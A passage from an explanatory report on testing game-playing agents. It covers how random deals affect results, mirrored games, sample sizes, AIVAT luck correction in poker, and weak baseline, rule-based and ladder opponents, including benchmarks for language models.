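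Two deterministic programs that play chess from the starting position will repeat the same game, so 1,000 such games contain no more information than one. The tester has to vary the starting position. A yearly tournament for programs that play Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, has used prepared, balanced starting positions since 2006. Balanced positions also offset the first player's advantage, which is enough to force a win from an empty Gomoku board.

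### How much a deal can decide

Goodman and colleagues measured the effect of the deal by replaying fixed deals many times. For each of 15 games, they drew 200 seeds and played each one 1,000 times. The players were identical MCTS agents, tuned separately for each game and given 50 milliseconds per decision. The agents' random choices varied between plays, so the same seed could produce different results. The researchers recorded how often the first player won on each seed.

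They called the difference between the highest and lowest of these 200 win rates the span. A span of 1.0 means that the first player always won on some deals and never won on others. Even if the deal had no effect, the span would not be zero, because 1,000 games give only an estimate of each win rate. Chance alone would produce a span of about 0.09. These are some of the results:

| Game | Players | Span | Span without the most extreme 5% of seeds | Seeds outside the range expected from chance |
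|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect 4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 2% |
| Diamant | 2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1% |
| Dominion | 2 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Seven Wonders | 3 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 72% |
| Colt Express | 2 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 86% |
| Catan | 3 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 81% |
| Sushi Go | 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 76% |
| Love Letter | 2 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 88% |
| Poker | 2 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 95% |

Connect 4 has no random elements, so its span of 0.08 is pure noise and provides a check on the method. Diamant's small span is more surprising, because the whole game consists of turning over random cards. This is probably because everyone in the mine faces the same cards, so a bad card hurts both players. Poker's span partly reflects the version that Goodman and colleagues used. Each player started with 50 chips and the larger of the two forced bets was 10, so a game often lasted a single hand. Good and bad cards would even out much more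 in a match of hundreds of hands.

Goodman and colleagues found that luck mattered more when both players improved together. They replayed the same 200 seeds with agents that moved at random and with MCTS agents that had 2, 10, 50 or 250 milliseconds per decision. In nearly every game, the effect of the seed grew with the agents' skill, though Hearts showed little sign of it. A random player will often waste a winning hand, but a strong player won't, and even a strong opponent can do little about it. If both played perfectly in a game where the deal is visible from the start, the deal alone would decide the winner.

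This result applies to players of equal strength. The researchers expect luck to narrow the gap between unequal players but did not test this. The result implies that measuring luck with weak agents can greatly underestimate it for strong ones.

A deal that is fair for one pair of agents can be unfair for another. On some seeds, the first player's win rate was significantly higher or lower at one time limit than at both the next shorter and the next longer one, so it did not rise or fall steadily with skill. This happened on 17% of seeds in Dominion and 16% in Poker, compared with about 2% expected by chance. A tester who picks balanced deals using one agent therefore cannot assume they will stay balanced for a better one.

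A weak agent can completely hide the effect of luck. In an earlier study, Goodman and colleagues found that the seed made no difference in Catan, although players have long complained that the random map favours some starting positions. Their MCTS agent was too weak to use a good position. When they trained a heuristic on games between progressively stronger agents and repeated the experiment, the span rose to 0.70, and on 95% of seeds the first player won between 4% and 56% of the games.

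The researchers also fixed the map and the dice separately. The span was 0.50 when they fixed only the map and 0.14 when they fixed only the dice. The map, which every player can see before the game begins, therefore matters much more than the order of the dice rolls. In Colt Express, a game about robbing a train, the random deal of characters put 66% of seeds outside the range expected from chance, compared with 7% for the layout of the train, so agents tested on it should swap characters as well as seats.

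### Why mirrored games vary less

Chance enters each game in two layers. The deal sets the agent's probability of winning, and the play then decides whether it wins. Goodman and colleagues proved that, for a single game, the second layer adds no uncertainty beyond the usual formula, even when deals are this unequal.

Let *X* be 1 if the agent wins and 0 if it loses, and let *p* be its probability of winning on a given deal. Across all deals, *p* has an average of *m*, so the average of *X* is also *m*. Because *X* can only be 0 or 1, *X*² is the same as *X*, and its average is *m* too. The variance of *X* is the average of *X*² minus the square of the average of *X*:

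Var(*X*) = *m* − *m*² = *m*(1 − *m*)

The variance of a single game's outcome depends only on the average win rate, *m*. An agent that wins 50% of the time on every deal has the same variance, 0.25, as one that always wins half the deals and always loses the rest. In both cases, each game is a Bernoulli draw, like a single toss of a possibly unfair coin.

The proof requires a fresh deal for every game. Suppose a tester plays 1,000 games of the short poker on only ten deals, 100 games on each, without exchanging seats. The tester learns accurately who wins on those ten deals, but ten deals are a tiny sample of poker. Given the variances that Goodman and colleagues found, this test would be about as precise as 18 games, each on a fresh deal.

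The proof also covers only wins and losses. When the result is a score, such as chips or victory points, the size of a lucky gain or loss matters as well as its probability.

Mirrored games change the calculation because the two results are no longer independent. If two identical agents play a deal twice, swapping seats, and the deal gives the first player a probability *p* of winning, agent A wins the first game with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*. On average it wins one of the two, whatever the deal. The variance of its total wins is 2*p*(1 − *p*) averaged over deals, or an average of *p*(1 − *p*) per game.

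For example, suppose the first player wins 90% of the time on half the deals and 10% on the other half. In single games, the variance is 0.25. In mirrored games, it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per game, so the tester needs only about a third as many games for the same precision. If the first player won 50% of the time on every deal, the variance would stay at 0.25 and mirroring would not reduce the number of games needed.

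Goodman and colleagues used their 200 seeds per game to estimate the gain in practice. The last column follows from their variances:

| Game | Variance per game, single games | Variance per game, mirrored pairs | Games saved for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots and Boxes | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0% |
| Dominion | 0.249 | 0.243 | 2% |
| Colt Express | 0.248 | 0.220 | 11% |
| Love Letter | 0.250 | 0.218 | 13% |
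| Sushi Go | 0.249 | 0.204 | 18% |
| Poker | 0.249 | 0.113 | 55% |

Mirroring helps only a little in most games, even in Love Letter, where the span was 0.99. The gain depends on the variance across all deals, and most Love Letter deals are less lopsided than the two extremes that set the span. Poker is the only game whose deals cluster near 0% and 100%. Goodman and colleagues report that mirroring narrows the 95% interval for 1,000 Poker games from 6.2 to 3.5 points. Their variances imply a width of about 4.2 points, which is still a large improvement. They describe their estimated savings in games as upper limits because they used a sample of deals.

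Plomecka and colleagues found a similar pattern in an arena run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, where 39 language models play ten games. The arena plays both seat orders on the same seed, and if only one of the two games took place, it plays the other later. When the researchers treated each mirrored pair as a unit, their error margins narrowed by 10% in poker and 12% in a bargaining game, but the average margin on the models' overall ratings stayed the same. The arena's poker matches last 100 hands, which may explain why the researchers gained less from pairing than Goodman and colleagues did in the short version.

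A tester usually does not know how the deals are distributed, and Goodman and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of games to estimate the distribution. With this method, the tester can instead add up each agent's points for every pair and calculate the variance from those totals, as for any other measurement. Mirroring requires no extra games and balances the seats, so it is worth doing even where it saves few games.

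### How many games a test needs

A win rate from *n* independent games has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true win rate. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the result. For an agent that wins about half its games, the interval is ±9.8 points after 100 games, ±3.1 after 1,000 and ±1.0 after 10,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many games. Althoefer uses the rule of thumb that the margin is at most 1/√*n*, which is 10 points for 100 games.

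An agent that wins 55 of 100 games could therefore be slightly worse than its opponent. Balla and colleagues also used 100 games per opponent to evaluate their PyTAG agents, so their results call for the same caution. In a four-player game, where an even share is 25%, the interval for 100 games is slightly narrower, at ±8.5 points, but it is larger relative to the win rate.

A tester can also work backwards from the difference that matters. Suppose an agent really wins 52% of its games, and the tester wants an 80% chance of showing that this is more than luck, using the usual 5% threshold. The number of games is

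*n* = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48)) / 0.02)² ≈ 4,900

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Because the difference of 0.02 is squared, small differences are very expensive to detect:

| True win rate | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

These figures are for two agents that play each other. Testers often compare two agents by how well each does against the same baseline, which takes many more games. If one wins 52% against the baseline and the other 50%, the tester needs about 9,800 games for each agent, or 19,600 in total, to tell them apart, because luck affects both win rates. Using the same deals for both agents reduces this number somewhat.

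Althoefer's experiments show that short tests can easily mislead. His agents played *k* random games after each legal move and chose the move with the best results. He matched each agent against one that played twice as many random games. In Fox and Hounds on a small board, the weaker side scored 48.6%, 50.3% and 49.8% at three of the highest values of *k*, over 2,000 games each. The margin of error is about 2.2 points, so none of these scores is distinguishable from 50%. At lower values of *k*, he played 200,000 games per pairing, enough to show that the stronger side's advantage first grew and then shrank. He suspects that other researchers called the advantage of extra search "rather constant" because they had played only a few hundred games, too few to reveal such changes.

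Chance in a game further raises the number of games needed. In ConHex, a board game without dice, the side with half as many random games scored as little as 21%. In Althoefer's own dice game, EinStein würfelt nicht, that side never scored below 43.5%. A tester would need about 20 games to detect the difference in ConHex and about 460 to detect the one in EinStein würfelt nicht. The two games differ in other ways too, but Althoefer attributes the smaller gap to dice levelling out differences in strength.

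Draws make each result less variable. If the agent scores *s* on average, counting a draw as half a win, and a fraction *d* of games are drawn, the variance is *s*(1 − *s*) − *d*/4. When half the games between two closely matched players are draws, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and about 2,450 games are enough to tell 52% from 50%. Testing in a game where draws are common does not necessarily take a smaller sample, though, because draws also pull the scores of unequal players towards 50%, which leaves a smaller difference to detect.

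The number of games needed must be calculated separately when agents are compared by score. In the Mahjong study, Agents 3 and 4 were 0.2 points apart after 24,576 games. A win in that game earns at least 32 points, so a single hand can outweigh such a difference. If the games had been independent, 0.2 points would be only about one standard error, which could easily be luck. Replaying each deal in all 24 seatings removes some of that luck, so the ranking that Wang and colleagues treat as correct may be right. But the order of these two agents was the only thing that changed between the tests, and it is the least certain part of the ranking.

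Money is the main limit when the players are language models. In the arena that Plomecka and colleagues describe, a chess game cost about $8 and a 100-hand poker match about $35. At those prices, 4,900 games between one pair of models would cost about $40,000 in chess and $170,000 in poker. The arena instead plays at most 20 chess games per seat order for each pair, a limit the researchers chose for practical reasons, not from a statistical calculation. An earlier chess tournament played all 40 games for each pair among 18 models, 6,120 games in total. The leader's expected score against the runner-up was about 51%, with an interval from 41% to 60%.

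Some tests are far smaller. In *Who is a Better Player* (2025), 20 players, most or all of them language models, met each other once in each of five board games in each of three tournaments. Each pair therefore played three games of each kind, so one player always moved first more often than the other. Two equal players would also finish 3–0 one time in four in a game without draws. The researchers averaged over many opponents, which helps, but each player still played only 57 games of each kind.

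### Many comparisons at once

The 5% threshold allows one false alarm in twenty when there is no real difference. With 39 models there are 741 pairs to compare, so if all the models were equal, about 37 pairs would still appear to differ. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/741, or about 0.007%. At that threshold, telling a 52% win rate from 50% takes about 14,600 games per pair.

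Most pairs in a large ranking are far apart, so mainly neighbours are hard to separate. In the arena's overall ranking, Plomecka and colleagues could separate 693 of the 741 pairs at the 95% level, but only 11 of the 38 adjacent pairs. Readers tend to care most about adjacent places, such as first and second.

Choosing the best of several versions of one agent causes the same error. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions that are all exactly as good as the baseline and plays 100 games with each. The best will score about 59% on average by luck alone. A simple remedy is to play the winner again on new seeds and report only the second result.

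### Correcting for luck with AIVAT

Four professionals played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against a program called Claudico over seven days. Claudico lost by more than nine big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Professionals consider that a huge margin, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) use this match in *AIVAT* to motivate a method that estimates how much of each result was luck and subtracts it.

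The tester can correct an agent's result for the luck of a card. Suppose one card in four would help the agent, and the tester estimates that the agent will win 10 chips on average if such a card comes and lose 2 if it doesn't. Before the card, the agent's position is therefore worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2 = 1 chip. If a good card comes, the agent was lucky by 9 chips, so the tester subtracts 9 from its final result. If a bad card comes, the tester adds 3.

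Over many hands, these corrections average zero, because 0.25 × (−9) + 0.75 × 3 = 0. This is true even if the estimates of 10 and −2 are badly wrong, since the expected value and the correction use the same estimates. Poor estimates remove less luck but do not favour either player.

An earlier method, MIVAT, corrected only for luck in the cards. Good poker players randomise their decisions, for instance by bluffing with some hands only part of the time, and a bluff can turn out well or badly. AIVAT also corrects for the luck in the agent's own random choices. If the tester knows that the agent would bluff 30% of the time, they can compare the choice the agent happened to make with the average of all its options.

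AIVAT also averages the result over every hand the agent could have held, weighting each by how likely the agent was to play it the way it did. This works because the opponent could not see the agent's cards, so it would have acted the same way whatever they were. The calculation requires the agent's full strategy but not the opponent's, so the method can be used against human opponents.

In one million hands of no-limit hold'em between copies of a fairly weak program, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation per hand from 26.0 chips to 8.1. MIVAT alone reduced it to 21.3. Since the number of hands a test needs grows with the square of the standard deviation, AIVAT cuts the number of hands by about a factor of ten. In another experiment, the same program lost to a stronger one by about 0.11 chips per hand. An 80% chance of detecting that loss would take about 450,000 hands with plain chip counts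 and 45,000 with AIVAT.

The saving depends on how good the value estimates are. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when the estimates came from the same near-perfect strategy that both players used, and between 48% and 75% when one player instead called or raised at random. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) links larger savings to better value estimates and reports that AIVAT worked even better in evaluations of DeepStack, a stronger poker program.

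Correcting for luck with AIVAT can change the apparent winner. The program Pluribus played 10,000 hands at six-player tables with professionals. By chip count, it lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. The AIVAT estimate was a win of 48, with a standard error of 25. The first result is uncertain enough to be consistent with the second. But the conclusion about who played better depends on the correction, so the tester should not be able to adjust it.

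In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) fitted AIVAT's value estimates to the Pluribus hands after they had been played. One set of estimates made all 14 players appear to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. For each player, they could also find one set that made the player appear to win and another that made the same player appear to lose, both with overwhelming statistical significance. AIVAT is guaranteed to favour nobody only if the tester fixes the value estimates before seeing the games.

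Kim and Sandholm also gave less weight to hands where the value estimates were uncertain, which they say reduces the number of hands needed by 43% compared with the unweighted version of their estimator. But the unweighted version had a standard error of 99, worse than the 88 of plain chip counts. The weighted version reached 75, so it needs about 27% fewer hands than chip counts. They did not have Pluribus's strategy, so they could correct only for luck in the cards.

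Most tests of tabletop agents would face a similar limit. Correcting for chance in a game like Catan is fairly simple, because a forward model contains the odds of every shuffle and dice roll, and a heuristic can supply the value estimates. But correcting for the agent's own choices requires the probability of every move it might have made with every hidden hand it might have held. A tree-search agent does not store these probabilities, so the tester would have to run the search again for each hand.

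## Random, one-step look-ahead and rule-based opponents

Researchers usually test a new agent first against easily built opponents that choose moves at random, look one move ahead, or follow handwritten rules for the game. These opponents run quickly, need no training, and play the same way across labs and over time. But beating a weak opponent may prove little, and it is not always obvious which of two such opponents is weaker.

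### The random player

A random player picks one of the legal moves with equal probability. This takes three lines in the code that Gaina and colleagues published for TAG. The player doesn't need a forward model, so it works in any game whose software can list the legal moves.

How the software lists the moves affects how the random player plays. In the Love Letter turn described earlier, the agent holds a Priest and a Guard and has nine legal moves, eight of which are Guard guesses, so a random player plays the Guard eight times in nine. If the player instead chose a card first and a guess second, the random player would play the Guard only half the time. Win rates against "random" in different frameworks are therefore not strictly comparable.

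### Looking one move ahead

A one-step look-ahead player uses the forward model to try every move once:

1. List the legal moves.
2. Apply each move to its own copy of the current state.
3. Score each resulting state with a heuristic, a function that gives a state a number estimating how good it is for the player.
4. Play the move with the highest score, choosing at random among ties.

A one-step look-ahead player ignores what the opponent will do next, so its skill comes entirely from the heuristic it uses to score states. Each TAG game comes with a heuristic, which researchers can replace. If the heuristic registers only wins and losses, nearly every state gets the same score, and the player moves at random until a move would end the game. Researchers who report results against a one-step look-ahead player should therefore say which heuristic it used.

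In Dots and Boxes, a reasonable heuristic can lose a won game. Players take turns drawing a line between neighbouring dots on a grid. Whoever draws the fourth side of a box scores a point and must move again. Suppose the score is level and six boxes remain. Two are side by side and lack only the line between them and the outer side of the right-hand box. The other four form a corridor in which each box has two sides drawn. As soon as one player draws any line there, the other can take all four boxes.

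There are seven legal moves, two at the pair and five in the corridor. Suppose the heuristic counts the player's boxes. The line between the pair completes the left-hand box and scores one point. The other six moves score nothing, so the player takes the box. It has to move again and takes the right-hand box for the same reason. The five corridor lines that remain all score the same, so the player draws one at random, and the opponent takes four boxes and wins 4–2.

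The winning move is to draw the outer side of the right-hand box, which scores nothing. The opponent can now complete both boxes with one line, but must then move again and open the corridor. The player takes the four boxes there and wins 4–2. (If the opponent opens the corridor without taking the pair, it loses all six.)

A better heuristic would also estimate who will have to open the corridor. It would score the greedy move at 2 − 4 = −2 and the sacrifice at 4 − 2 = +2, so the same one-step player would choose correctly. But writing that heuristic requires a good understanding of the game. Balla and colleagues also warn that hand-written heuristics carry their authors' biases and limit the styles of play an agent can show.

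Hidden cards cause a different problem, because the player tries its moves on a copy of the game in which the software has reshuffled them. In the earlier Love Letter example, eleven cards are unseen. If the player tries every Guard guess on the same copy, it will name whichever card the shuffle dealt to the opponent. That guess is right only when the opponent's real card is of the same type. The two cards are independent draws from the unseen cards, so they match 17/121, or 14%, of the time. A random guess among the eight card types is right 12.5% of the time, and the best guess 18%. The one-step player probably gains less from its Guard guesses than from avoiding disastrous moves, such as playing the Princess, which knocks out whoever plays it.

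Looking one move ahead takes little compute when there are few moves. When Balla and colleagues trained agents on two-player Diamant, the software ran at about 1,950 steps per second against a random opponent and 1,930 against one-step look-ahead. In Stratego, which has far more moves to try, switching from the random opponent to look-ahead cut the speed from 184 steps per second to 25.

### Training and testing against the same opponent

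The first PyTAG study, from 2023, trained a separate agent against each opponent and then reported how often it beat that same opponent. Every agent trained for a million steps and received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Balla and colleagues also tried giving the agents a memory, but it did not help in any game. These are the win rates over the last 100 games of training:

| Players | Game | Against random | Against one-step look-ahead |
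|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tic-Tac-Toe | 96% | 100% |
| 2 | Diamant | 82% | 85% |
| 2 | Love Letter | 93% | 52% |
| 2 | Exploding Kittens | 74% | 77% |
| 2 | Stratego | 26% | 2% |
| 4 | Diamant | 86% | 75% |
| 4 | Love Letter | 59% | 21% |
| 4 | Exploding Kittens | 35% | 22% |

One-step look-ahead was clearly a harder opponent than the random player in Love Letter, but the agent did about equally well against both in two-player Tic-Tac-Toe, Diamant and Exploding Kittens. The Tic-Tac-Toe agent won every game against one-step look-ahead in three moves, the fewest possible, so the opponent never blocked a line and the agent could win the same way every time. Games against the random player, which sometimes blocks by accident, took 3.19 moves on average.

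Stratego's low win rates are misleading because TAG declares a draw once each player has made 400 moves. The agent's average reward was 0.24 against random and −0.01 against one-step look-ahead. A draw earns 0, so these averages and the win rates imply that the agent drew about 72% of its games against random and 95% against one-step look-ahead, and lost only 2% or 3% against each. If a draw counts as half a win, it scored about 62% against random and 50% against one-step look-ahead. Balla and colleagues say the one-step player was good at avoiding defeat.

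Every game in the table was against an opponent the agent had trained with, which is how the Tic-Tac-Toe agents could score so well and still fail against tree search.

### Testing one agent against three opponents

In the 2024 study, Balla and colleagues trained agents by self-play and used the baselines only for testing. They also tested against TAG's standard tree-search player, which they had not tuned for any game. They trained separate agents with rewards based on winning or losing and on the running score. An agent's win rate could vary widely with the opponent. In two-player Diamant, the agent trained on wins beat random 72% of the time and one-step look-ahead 99% of the time. In Dots and Boxes, the agent trained on score won every game against random and none against one-step look-ahead.

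| Players | Game | Reward | Random | One-step look-ahead | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tic-Tac-Toe | Win | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 2 | Diamant | Win | 72% | 99% | 26% |
| 2 | Diamant | Score | 56% | 99% | 13% |
| 2 | Love Letter | Win | 80% | 22% | 17% |
| 2 | Love Letter | Score | 75% | 22% | 16% |
| 2 | Exploding Kittens | Win | 51% | 49% | 31% |
| 2 | Stratego | Win | 91% | 95% | 88% |
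| 2 | Dots and Boxes | Win | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Dots and Boxes | Score | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Sushi Go | Win | 53% | 64% | 0% |
| 2 | Sushi Go | Score | 81% | 88% | 1% |
| 4 | Diamant | Win | 50% | 98% | 13% |
| 4 | Diamant | Score | 33% | 99% | 7% |
| 4 | Love Letter | Win | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | Love Letter | Score | 42% | 9% | 3% |
| 4 | Sushi Go | Win | 27% | 31% | 13% |
| 4 | Sushi Go | Score | 76% | 88% | 5% |

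Each figure comes from 100 games, five at each of the last 20 checks during training, when the agent was still changing. Small differences between columns therefore mean little.

In 9 of the 17 rows, the agent won more often against one-step look-ahead than against random. The gaps are largest in Diamant, where the researchers in the earlier study had noticed that both baselines went back to camp too soon. A heuristic that counts only banked gems would explain this for the one-step player, because going home raises the score at once and staying does not. The random player stays half the time, so one time in eight it stays for three more cards, and it sometimes comes home with a large haul.

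In Dots and Boxes, the agent trained on score might seem either perfect or useless, depending on the opponent. A win rate of 0% or 100% also doesn't show how much stronger one player is. An agent with a true win rate of 3% would still lose 100 games in a row about 5% of the time, so zero wins in 100 games rules out little beyond rates above 3%. Because the agent lost every game to both tree search and one-step look-ahead, its results also can't show whether tree search is the stronger of the two.

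The Dots and Boxes agent trained on wins did worse than random, with a 23% win rate in the two-player game. Balla and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible moves, infrequent rewards, and an input that listed the lines without showing which were adjacent. Random opponents help catch such failures because an agent that loses to them usually has a fault in its training or software.

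In Stratego, the agent beat all three opponents, but this may be weak evidence of skill because the researchers suspect that the baselines cope badly with long games, hidden pieces and thousands of possible moves. By contrast, in 2023, agents trained directly against random and one-step look-ahead won only 26% and 2% of games, respectively. Those agents may have had little to learn from, because nearly all their games against one-step look-ahead ended in draws.

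Skill matters in Exploding Kittens, since agents trained against the two simplest opponents in the 2023 study won 74% and 77% of their games. The self-play agent won only about half its games against the same opponents, so it had not learned that skill.

These agents are now mainly of historical interest. Balla and colleagues were testing whether learning worked in TAG at all, and their small networks could train in a few hours on a laptop. They noted that all their results were relative to the strength of the opponents. Later work with TAG includes studies of multiplayer tree search and of skill and randomness, according to the project page *Tabletop Games Framework (TAG)*.

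Researchers have also begun to use language models to write code for playing TAG games. *From Code to Play* (2024) did this for 12 of them. Because the games are complex, the researchers did not ask the models for a complete playing program. According to Zhang and colleagues, the aim was to generate the functions that search agents use to evaluate positions, which are the most important part of a one-step player. In Zhang and colleagues' own arena, a random player finished ahead of 0.8% of its language-model opponents and a heuristic player finished ahead of 10.0%.

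### Rules written by a person

A rule-based player often works like a one-step look-ahead player with a heuristic made for one game. Malla (2025) gives an example in *AI Agents for the Dhumbal Card Game*. Dhumbal is a South Asian card game in which players try to hold a low total. On each turn, a player discards a single card, a set of the same rank or a run in one suit, then draws a card. A player who starts a turn with 10 points or fewer may declare "Jhyap", which ends the round. The declarer wins if their total is the lowest and is penalized otherwise.

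Malla wrote four rule-based players. The Aggressive player declares as soon as it can, and the Conservative player waits for 7 points or fewer. The Balanced player always declares at 5 or fewer, but only sometimes between 6 and 10. The Opportunistic player changes its threshold depending on whether it is ahead or behind in coins.

The Aggressive player scores each possible discard by adding up:

- the points it removes from the hand
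- 2 for each card discarded
- 3 if the cards form a run
- 50 if the remaining hand is worth 10 or less
- 10 times the fraction of the hand's value that it removes.

The formula also multiplies the total by 1.2, which doesn't change the ranking of the discards. Suppose the player holds two kings, a 4, a 3 and a 2, worth 13 + 13 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 35 points. Discarding both kings leaves 9 points and scores 26 + 4 + 50 + 7.4 = 87.4. Discarding one king scores 13 + 2 + 3.7 = 18.7. If the 4, 3 and 2 are of the same suit, discarding them as a run scores 9 + 6 + 3 + 2.6 = 20.6. The player discards both kings because that earns the 50-point bonus for getting under the limit for declaring.

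In 1,024 rounds among the four rule-based players, the Aggressive player won 35%, compared with an even share of 25%. Malla then tested it against a random player, a player trained by reinforcement learning, and a version of tree search designed for hidden cards. Over another 1,024 rounds, the Aggressive player won 88.3%, tree search 9.0%, the trained player 1.5%, and the random player just over 1%.

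This doesn't show that rules are better than search or learning in general. Malla's tree search judged positions by playing them out with random moves, which may be a poor guide in a game that depends on declaring at the right time. The trained agent earned a point for every legal discard or draw, which may have encouraged it to prolong rounds. Still, a tester who used only the random player would have missed a much stronger opponent that is quick to write. Similarly, *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani, 2026) found that Gin Rummy agents could beat a random player over 99% of the time and still lose most of their games to a fixed set of rules.

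### Ladders of fixed opponents

A single opponent is usually too easy or too hard, as the win rates of 0% and 100% in the PyTAG results show. One solution is to rank many opponents by strength and find where the agent stops winning. *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models in eight games. Its opponents come from Botzone, an online platform where people have submitted over 200,000 game-playing programs, or bots. Because the opponents are fixed, adding a new model requires only that model's matches against them. If models played only each other, each new model would have to play all the others, and the ranking would change depending on which models were included.

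Level 0 is a random player. For each higher level, Li and colleagues chose up to four bots that use different playing methods and typically beat the level below 70–90% of the time. A model moves up if it wins at least half its games, not counting draws. Its rating combines the level it fails to pass with its progress there, which is twice its win rate. A model that wins 34% of its games at level 1 is rated "level 1, 68%".

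The main test covered five language models released in 2025. This table gives the level where each got stuck, without the progress figure, for all the games except Tic-Tac-Toe:

| Model | Gomoku | Ataxx | Reversi | Chess | Texas hold'em | Fight the Landlord | Mahjong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Cleared all | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
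| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| *Highest level available* | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the strongest model in most games. Luck could not plausibly explain its 28 wins and 3 losses against the level 3 bots in Gomoku. But the levels are a less reliable measure of skill than they appear. In Texas hold'em, Gemini's win-loss record was 32–28 at level 1, 32–32 at level 2 and 32–30 at level 3. GPT-5.2 went 30–32 at level 1, the first level above random, and did not advance. Gemini had only two more wins at that level, yet it went on to pass every level. A player as strong as the level 3 bots should also have beaten the level 1 bots much more often than 53% of the time.

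Promotion also requires a model only to match a level, not beat it. DeepSeek-3.2 cleared level 0 in hold'em by winning 8 of its 16 matches against the random player. An agent as good as a random player would pass that test about 60% of the time. GPT-5.2 cleared level 1 in chess with 3 wins, 28 draws and 1 loss. It passes whether draws are excluded (a 75% win rate) or counted as half a win (53%), but only four of its games were decisive. It then lost all 32 games at level 2, because the available chess bots are far apart in strength.

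Li and colleagues warn that levels cannot be compared between games. In Botzone's own rankings, the level 4 bots in Fight the Landlord outrank about 98% of the bots for that game, but the level 5 bots in Ataxx outrank only 33%. Gemini's 5 in Ataxx is therefore a weaker result than its 4 in Fight the Landlord, though it cleared neither level.

### An opponent with a dial

In *Cards Against Contamination*, Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) built one opponent with adjustable strength instead of collecting bots. Their benchmark, TCG-Bench, uses a new two-player card game in which each player starts with 10 life points and tries to reduce the other's to zero. For each legal move, the opponent simulates *k* random continuations to the end of the game, then picks the move that won most often. Like Althoefer's agents in the previous section, it is a one-step look-ahead player whose heuristic is the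 average result of random play. It does not see the language model's hand.

Increasing *k* makes the opponent stronger. These were the average win rates of the language models:

| Random continuations per move (*k*) | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8% |
| 2 | 24.3% |
| 5 | 13.1% |
| 10 | 10.7% |
| 100 | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |

Each tenfold increase in *k* cut the win rate by 50% to 70%. Not every model played at every setting, so some averages cover different groups of models. Varying *k* still gives a smooth difficulty scale, and the hardest setting leaves plenty of room for better models. A tester can also describe an agent by the value of *k* at which it wins half its games. Grok-3 Mini, the best model at the lowest setting, won 53.4% of its games against *k* = 1 and 18.2% against *k* = 2.

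Alrashed and colleagues conclude that current models play worse than a random player, but this doesn't hold for every model, and the low scores partly reflect formatting errors. If a model's answer did not follow the required format, the software played a random legal move instead. When the researchers relaxed the format and searched the answer for a legal move, Qwen3-235B's win rate rose from about 20% to 33% at *k* = 2. The change mainly replaced some random moves with the model's own, so those moves must have been better than random.

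They also tried an MCTS opponent, expecting it to provide another scale. Although MCTS is the more sophisticated method, it was the weaker opponent in these games. Qwen3-235B won about 66% of its games against MCTS with a budget of 2 and 56% with a budget of 10, compared with 33% and 12% against the simpler opponent. The budgets may not be equal, since the simpler opponent runs *k* continuations for every legal move, while MCTS appears to share its budget among all of them. With three or four legal moves per turn, a budget of 2 is too small to try each move once.

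The game's engine is public, but Alrashed and colleagues keep 30 of its cards secret so that models cannot train on them. To show the risk, they trained a small model on a mixture that included 2,000 examples of strong play generated by simulation, and its win rate at *k* = 5 rose from 16% to 30%. Public opponents are therefore a less reliable test once developers can train against them.

### What a win against each opponent supports

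Beating a random player shows that an agent can handle the rules and that its choices are better than random ones. In a game with a lot of luck, a small winning margin shows this only if the test includes enough games. Losing to a random player is more informative, because it points to a specific fault that the developer should find before running any other test.

Beating a one-step look-ahead player shows that an agent plays better than a player that maximises a particular heuristic one move at a time. That would suggest some planning in Dots and Boxes, but in Diamant it may only show that the agent stays in the mine a little longer. The simplest check is to have the random and one-step players play each other first. If the random player wins, the tester should replace the heuristic or stop treating one-step look-ahead as the harder test.

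A win over a rule-based player supports a stronger claim than a win over a random or one-step look-ahead player, because the rules encode one person's understanding of the game. But the player's rules never change, so an agent that trained against it may have learned only to exploit one weakness. The claim is better supported if the agent never trained against that player.

On a ladder, the evidence of a model's strength is its record against the bots at each level, not the level number. A model that wins 28 games and loses 3 is clearly better than those bots, while one that wins 32 and loses 32 is only about as good as them. If the opponent's strength is adjustable, testers can report the setting at which the agent wins as often as it loses, then test new agents at that setting to see whether they have improved.

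## How a tree-search opponent chooses its moves

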